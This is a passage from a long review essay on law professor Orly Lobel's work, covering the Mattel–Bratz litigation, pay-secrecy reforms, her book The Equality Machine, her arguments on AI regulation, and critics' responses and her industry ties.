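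Matt Bodie, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2015, admired it but raised a more basic objection. People in a company produce things together, and someone has to decide what belongs to whom. An employee who leaves with an idea may be taking credit, and money, for work that colleagues helped do. Bodie thought that, at their best, rules on trade secrets and employee work could protect the group against this. He was more troubled that managers who answer to shareholders decide how to divide the proceeds.

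His objection is good, but it doesn't help Mattel much. According to Kozinski, most of the value of Bratz came from work done at MGA after Bryant had left Mattel. If the people who developed the dolls deserve the reward, Mattel had a weak claim to the brand, and the case for giving all of it to Bryant was weak too.

### Barbie and the reviews

Much of the book is about Barbie. On a trip in 1956, Ruth Handler of Mattel came across Bild Lilli, a sexualised German doll for adults, and Mattel made a tamer version for American girls. It later bought off Lilli's patent holder. Lobel enjoys the irony that a company so protective of its doll had based it on someone else's. She also objects to what Barbie taught girls about their bodies. Slumber Party Barbie, from 1965, came with a scale fixed at 110 pounds and a diet book whose first rule was "Don't eat!"

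Mattel also tried to control how other people portrayed Barbie. It sued over the pop group Aqua's song "Barbie Girl" and over Tom Forsythe's photographs of naked Barbies among kitchen appliances, and lost both times. These cases fit the theme of a company that sues too readily, but they have little to do with employees. Aqua and Forsythe had never signed a contract with Mattel, and they could defend their work as parody, which Bryant could not.

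Bartow (2019), a law professor, praised *You Don't Own Me* warmly in *Barbie in Bondage*. She read the book as making two central claims. One is about Barbie's place in the conflict between gender equality and traditional roles, and the other is that companies that put their resources into intellectual property lawsuits instead of innovation are likely to fail. She also noted that Bratz dolls were more racially diverse than Barbie but had more sex appeal, which makes it awkward to treat their success as progress for girls.

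Jill Lepore went further in *The New Yorker*, writing that without their makeup and clothes the Bratz dolls would look like "emaciated babies" (quoted in Bowdoin College's *In New Yorker Article on Bratz Dolls vs. Barbie*, 2018). She also criticized selling dolls as role models, writing that "empowerment feminism is a cynical sham" (quoted in New Savanna's *Barbie, Bratz, IP, and #MeToo*, 2018). She did call Lobel's account of the litigation "hair-raising".

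Most reviewers liked the storytelling. The *Wall Street Journal* called the book "brisk and engaging" and described Mattel's legal campaign as "scorched-earth", though Lobel's website shows the more favorable excerpts. Eli Wald recommended the book to lawyers for its portraits of judges and law firms in a 2018 review for Jotwell, where praise is expected because academics write there to recommend work they like.

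The harshest review, Decker's *Barbie, Bratz, and a Pulp Fiction Take on the Litigation* (2018), came from someone with ties to MGA's side. Decker had worked at a law firm that advised on part of the case and had written a successful motion against a related Mattel suit. She still called Lobel's slant against Mattel "glaring". Lobel presents Bryant as an underpaid artist, but he had recruited other Mattel employees to work on Bratz in secret and told the company he was leaving the doll business. Decker also thought Larson's rulings were legally sound, and complained that too little of the book dealt with the trials.

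Her complaint about Bryant is the most serious because it affects the argument as well as the tone. Readers may sympathise with a designer who draws at home on a Sunday but feel differently about one who works for a competitor while his employer is still paying him.

### How typical the case is

The case is unusual because few ideas become a billion-dollar brand and few departing employees have a new employer willing to spend a fortune defending them. Bryant's own decision to settle before trial is probably closer to what an ordinary employee would do. The case is also a poor test of assignment agreements, since Mattel could have objected to some of his double dealing even if he had never signed one.

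The contract Bryant signed was much more ordinary than the lawsuit over it. *Enforceability TBD*, by Lobel, describes how employers often present such terms to new staff as a standard form to take or leave. In 2015 she cited a count of only eight states with laws limiting these terms. Google's agreement is broader than Bryant's. Since the appeal depended on a few ambiguous words, other companies could avoid Mattel's problem by rewriting their forms. Decker thought that was the lesson they took from the case.

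An unusual lawsuit can still influence people who are never sued. Lobel cites research showing that when a company gets a reputation for enforcing its patents aggressively, its inventors become less likely to join or start a competitor. Designers who heard about Bryant's case could plausibly have become more cautious too. But the research is about patent suits, and for assignment agreements Lobel relies heavily on individual stories like Brown's and Bryant's. These stories show how far an employer can go, but not how often employers go that far or how many products never get made as a result.

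## From employment law to AI and equality

Lobel came to technology through her work on employment. In 2016 she published "The Law of the Platform" in the *Minnesota Law Review*, about companies such as Uber that run online markets connecting customers with the people who serve them. In 2018 she and Kenneth Bamberger published an article on platforms' market power. Platforms manage people largely through data and software, so studying how they treat workers soon requires studying algorithms.

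She also wrote about secrecy. In 2016 she wrote in *Fortune* about Fox News, whose former presenter Gretchen Carlson had accused its chairman, Roger Ailes, of sexual harassment. In 2018 Lobel argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) were "out of control". An employee who complains alone risks more than one who complains with others, and an NDA can keep victims of the same manager from finding each other. In 2022 Lobel, Carlson and four others published a policy report on reining in NDAs, according to the CV on the University of San Diego site.

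Lobel's "Exit, Voice & Innovation" (2020) takes its title from Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a book about people who can either leave or complain when their organisation lets them down. Someone who faces harassment or low pay may have signed both a noncompete, which makes it harder to leave, and an NDA, which makes it harder to complain.

### Pay secrecy and the gender gap

In *Knowledge Pays* (*Columbia Law Review*, 2020), Lobel asked why women still earned less than men more than fifty years after Congress required equal pay for equal work. She listed several causes, including direct bias and differences in negotiation and occupation. But she blamed much of the law's failure on the fact that employers know what everyone earns and employees usually don't.

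Suppose a company pays a man $90,000 and a woman $80,000 for the same job. If she doesn't know his salary, she can't ask for the same pay or sue over the difference. If both then move to a company that offers new staff 5 percent more than they earned before, he gets $94,500 and she gets $84,000. The gap has grown by $500, even though the second employer applied the same rule to both.

More than a dozen states had passed pay equity laws in the three years before the article, and Lobel sorted the reforms by how they affect information about pay. Some protect employees who tell each other what they earn. Others stop employers from asking applicants about past pay, so that a woman's low salary in one job doesn't hold down her pay in the next. A third kind makes employers explain pay differences between "substantially similar" jobs, whereas federal law covers only equal jobs.

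The bans on asking about past pay were the most contested. A business group challenged Philadelphia's ban in court, and federal judges disagreed about whether an employer could defend unequal pay by citing employees' pay at previous jobs. The Ninth Circuit held in 2018 that it could not. The Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2019, and the Ninth Circuit reached the same result in 2020.

Lobel defended the bans but expected more from regular pay reporting, which the Obama administration had ordered and the Trump administration suspended in 2017. She also proposed that employment contracts tell people they may discuss their salaries. She wanted companies to look for pay gaps themselves, too. Some states already encouraged this by giving legal protection to employers that audit their pay and correct gaps. This was another form of new governance, with software now available to do much of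 the checking.

An annual audit misses what happens between audits. Software can check every raise and job offer, but only if the employer records each person's sex, race and pay. Lobel had spent years criticising employers for controlling too much information, and she now proposed collecting more of it and letting employees and regulators see it.

Later evidence on these reforms is mixed. Bigley (2025), in the *Temple Law Review*, finds that pay transparency laws appear to have narrowed the gender pay gap, but cites preliminary economic research suggesting that they may also lower pay overall. If giving one worker a raise means giving others the same raise, an employer has good reason to refuse. By 2023 Lobel acknowledged studies suggesting that bans on asking about past salary may widen pay gaps, and said that whether the bans work depends on the setting.

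In "Biopolitical Opportunities" (2021), she extended the argument beyond pay. Companies already profit from data about people's bodies and behaviour, and she considered how governments could use the same data to make society fairer.

### The Equality Machine

Lobel gave two main reasons for writing *The Equality Machine* in a talk at New York University, released as the Engelberg Center's recording *The Equality Machine FUNTIME BOOK PARTY* (2023). The first was her experience with her daughter, who has type 1 diabetes and uses a glucose sensor and an insulin pump that together set the dose more accurately than the family could. The second was irritation with what she was reading. Books about algorithms had titles such as *Weapons of Math Destruction* and *Automating Inequality*, and she kept finding the same few stories of failure in the press, scholarly articles and congressional hearings.

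In the book, Lobel accepts that those failures happened. She argues that digital technology is here to stay, so people who care about equality should help direct it, and that an automated system should be judged by whether it does better than the people who would otherwise decide. Gillis (2023) wrote in *The Transparency Machine* that this position is unnatural for law professors, who are more comfortable as "technology alarmists". Lobel applies the test to areas including medicine, dating, care and chatbots, but hiring is the closest to her own field.

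Suppose a company's software shortlists 10 percent of the men who apply and 6 percent of the women. Its engineers can remove one piece of information at a time, such as gaps in employment, and rerun the same applications until they find what causes the difference. Nobody can test a manager this way, because he cannot judge the same applicants afresh and may not know why he preferred the ones he chose. In the NYU talk, Lobel cited her experiments with Feldman, which found that people are bad at understanding their own motives. An algorithm's workings may be just as hard to understand, but someone can check the record of its results.

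Lobel thinks discrimination law should focus less on what goes into a hiring decision and more on who gets hired. The law often forbids employers to consider race or sex, but she would sometimes let hiring software use both to correct for bias.

Critics of hiring algorithms usually cite Amazon's recruiting software. It learned from the company's past hiring, which favored men, so it favored men too. Lobel points out that Amazon tested the program, found the bias and never used it to hire anyone. She also thinks the design is out of date. Newer systems can look for promising applicants unlike those the company has hired before, and an employer can use a second algorithm to check whether the first one's choices are diverse.

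The Amazon case supports Lobel's point that bias in hiring software can be detected, but it also shows the risk of leaving detection to the company that uses the software. Amazon audited its own tool in private, and the public learned of it from a Reuters report in 2018. A company that finds bias in a program it has already used on thousands of applicants has an obvious reason to keep quiet. A popular hiring program can also do more damage than a biased manager, because it can reject the same person at dozens of companies.

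Lobel's evidence that hiring software does better in practice is weaker. She writes that automated screening is "often comparatively more predictive and inclusive than human screening" and cites a 2020 working paper by Danielle Li and colleagues, which compared how different hiring algorithms affect diversity. Such a comparison can show that design matters, but not that employers buy the better designs or that recruiters follow a balanced shortlist. A proper test would give the same applicants to recruiters and to the software, then follow the people each chose. Until someone has done that for the tools companies use, the safer conclusion is that biased software is easier to correct than a biased manager, if somebody has access to it and a reason to correct it.

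### The Law of AI for Good

In *The Law of AI for Good*, published in the *Florida Law Review* in December 2023, Lobel used the book's argument to criticize the American and European policy proposals of the time for dealing almost entirely with risk. The article is the fullest statement of her views on AI regulation.

Lobel calls the focus on harm inaccurate because it counts only some of the harms. People who report that a program reads X-rays slightly worse than two expert radiologists forget that many patients will never have two. A single driverless car crash makes the news, unlike the crashes human drivers cause every day. Critics also treat an early failure as permanent. Researchers at MIT found that facial recognition was least accurate for darker-skinned women, and she thinks more representative data can largely solve that problem.

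Lobel also thinks the focus on harm produces worse law, because it leads governments to forbid things and neglect what they could usefully require. Her main example is a 2022 report by the Federal Trade Commission. Congress had asked the agency how AI could help fight harmful material online, such as scams and hate speech. The 82-page report described many promising tools but advised Congress to "generally steer clear" of laws that would push companies to use them. Lobel complains that the commission treated the persistence of hate speech as evidence against the software, without considering how well human moderators do or how many of them a platform would need.

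The commission had a better reason for caution than she acknowledges. It warned that platforms under pressure to remove material quickly would also remove lawful speech, and that such laws might violate the First Amendment. More accurate software would reduce the removal of lawful speech but would not settle the constitutional question.

Lobel proposes two new rights to balance the ones lawmakers were already offering. The first is a right to an automated decision. One survey she cites found 41 laws and proposals that require a human somewhere in the process. She would keep people out where they make the result worse and let agencies require automation once it is clearly safer. Research she cites found that people and algorithms deciding together often do worse than the algorithm alone. In one experiment, radiologists rated the same advice lower in quality when they thought it came from a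 machine. A rule that AI must always identify itself could therefore lead doctors to ignore good advice.

The second is a right to be counted. Medical researchers long left women and minorities out of clinical trials, so an algorithm trained on that data will probably serve them worse. Privacy law usually requires companies to collect as little data as possible. Lobel argues instead for "data maximization", in which governments sometimes require fuller data and then regulate its use. She had made a similar case in *Time* in October 2022, and said on Future Hindsight's podcast *AI for Equality* (2022) that society should weigh privacy against its other values.

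Her argument is weakest on privacy. She acknowledges the fear that governments will use phone and health data against women who seek abortions, and replies that abortion is also a matter of equality, health and dignity, which a narrow focus on privacy misses. Even if that is right as legal theory, it does not help a woman whose phone has already recorded her visit to a clinic. A government can also start using data for a new purpose long after collecting them.

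Her practical proposals are less controversial. Governments could fund testbeds, where researchers evaluate AI systems under controlled conditions, and "sandboxes", where companies try out new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. They could also pay outsiders to find bias, as software companies pay people to find security flaws. Lobel takes the sandbox idea partly from the European Union's draft AI law, so European policy was not quite as one-sided as she says.

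One of Lobel's examples comes from workplace safety, her earliest subject. OSHA has far too few inspectors, and researchers used machine learning to estimate which workplaces it should have visited. They calculated that better choices could have prevented more than twice as many injuries and produced over $1 billion in social value over a decade. By Lobel's own standard, this is a good use of AI because the researchers compared the algorithm with the agency's actual choices. But the results are estimates from past records, and employers might behave differently if they learned how the software chose workplaces.

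Many of her other examples, from tracking plastic in the oceans to chatbots for student loans, come without such a comparison. Lobel says that she is not evaluating them and wants policymakers to do so. That is reasonable for a law article, but it means the article is better at showing what governments fail to ask than how often AI is the better choice.

Lobel herself also describes a legal obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress to make rules that transform a part of the economy. A rule ordering an industry to automate would be easy to challenge on that ground. Courts can readily stop ambitious rules that rest on general statutes, as happened with the FTC's noncompete ban.

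### Critics and replies

*The Equality Machine* had a warm reception. *The Economist* named it one of the best books of 2022 and praised its "intellectual jiu-jitsu", according to Lobel's page for the book. The most detailed discussion came in March 2023, when the *Yale Journal on Regulation* published Notice & Comment's *Symposium on Orly Lobel's "The Equality Machine"*, with an introduction, eleven essays and a reply. Rachel Arnow-Richman, who led the symposium, and Mark Lemley had both written with Lobel before. The group was friendly, but two of the essays made serious objections.

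In *Dreams and Dystopia* (2023), Bodie thought the book's evidence undercut its optimism. The book describes so many sexist chatbots, biased medical tools and cases of online abuse that he found it hard to stay hopeful. He argued that data record what people have already done, so technical fixes cannot remove prejudice from the culture that produced the data.

Bodie's sharper point was about class, saying that Lobel writes mostly about inequality between groups, especially men and women, and much less about what technology does to workers as a whole. His example was Fiverr, an online market for freelance services that Lobel advises. In the book, Lobel discusses the pay gap between men and women on the site but does not question the company's treatment of all its freelancers as independent contractors, who lack most employee protections in the United States.

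In *Reply to the Dream Team* (2023), Lobel called this a fair question. She described her values as social democratic and said she had deliberately left some choices open, because reasonable societies balance freedom and equality differently. She also wants the law to give the public much more access to private data and AI, which would take power from the largest companies. This answers the charge that she ignores economic power, but not the one about contractors, because a platform could use an algorithm to pay men and women the same and still leave both without sick pay.

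In *On the Need For (and Difficulties of) Reaching A "Mature Position" About AI* (2023), Tamir and Kenneth agreed that policy should weigh benefits as well as risks, but found Lobel's book complacent in places, including its chapter on robots that help care for old and sick people. Lobel reports that patients do better with these robots and staff have less to do. Tamir and Kenneth replied that caring for others can teach people empathy, and that a society that hands this work to machines may never ask whether it should value and organise care differently.

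They also defended Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru came to believe that companies' ethics departments serve the companies, and that change must come from outside. Lobel prefers to work with companies and steer them. Tamir and Kenneth pointed out that harsh outside criticism may be what makes companies willing to be steered.

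Lobel took the warning about complacency seriously, but wrote that thoughtful people who refuse to take part leave the technology to the few who already control it. Tamir and Kenneth had not proposed boycotting AI, though her argument is a good answer to anyone who does. She said little about whether people should do the caring, and comparing results cannot settle that question if the work has value for the person who does it.

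Lobel most firmly rejected the idea that optimism about AI means less regulation. In principle she is right, since compulsory data collection and a duty to automate would both be large interventions. But a company that dislikes regulation could still use her criticism of the existing safeguards and ignore the rest of her argument.

### Policy work and industry ties

Lobel has taken these arguments to governments. Her CV says that in 2023 she was a G7 representative to a Japanese task force on digital transformation, which reported to the World Economic Forum, and that she spoke at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva. In March 2024 she testified to the California Assembly on AI regulation.

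She also advises companies and industry groups. She has been a policy consultant for Fiverr since 2021, on subjects that include content moderation and child protection. In 2023 she joined the advisory board of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, and a data policy council at the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies. She was also on the advisory board of Sonah.AI. Her CV lists all these roles as current in about 2024. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another think tank, hosted the event *Book Talk on "The Equality Machine" With Orly Lobel* (2022). She cites ITIF's account of the "techlash" in her 2023 article.

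Some of these organisations have a stake in the rules she writes about, especially those on data collection and platform work. But she was already arguing for cooperation between regulators and companies in 2004, long before she advised Fiverr, so the ties do not explain where her views came from.

Her CV lists five more articles on AI for 2024, some still forthcoming at the time. "Automation Rights" discusses the right to an automated decision, and "Do We Need to Know What Is Artificial?" returns to whether AI should have to identify itself.
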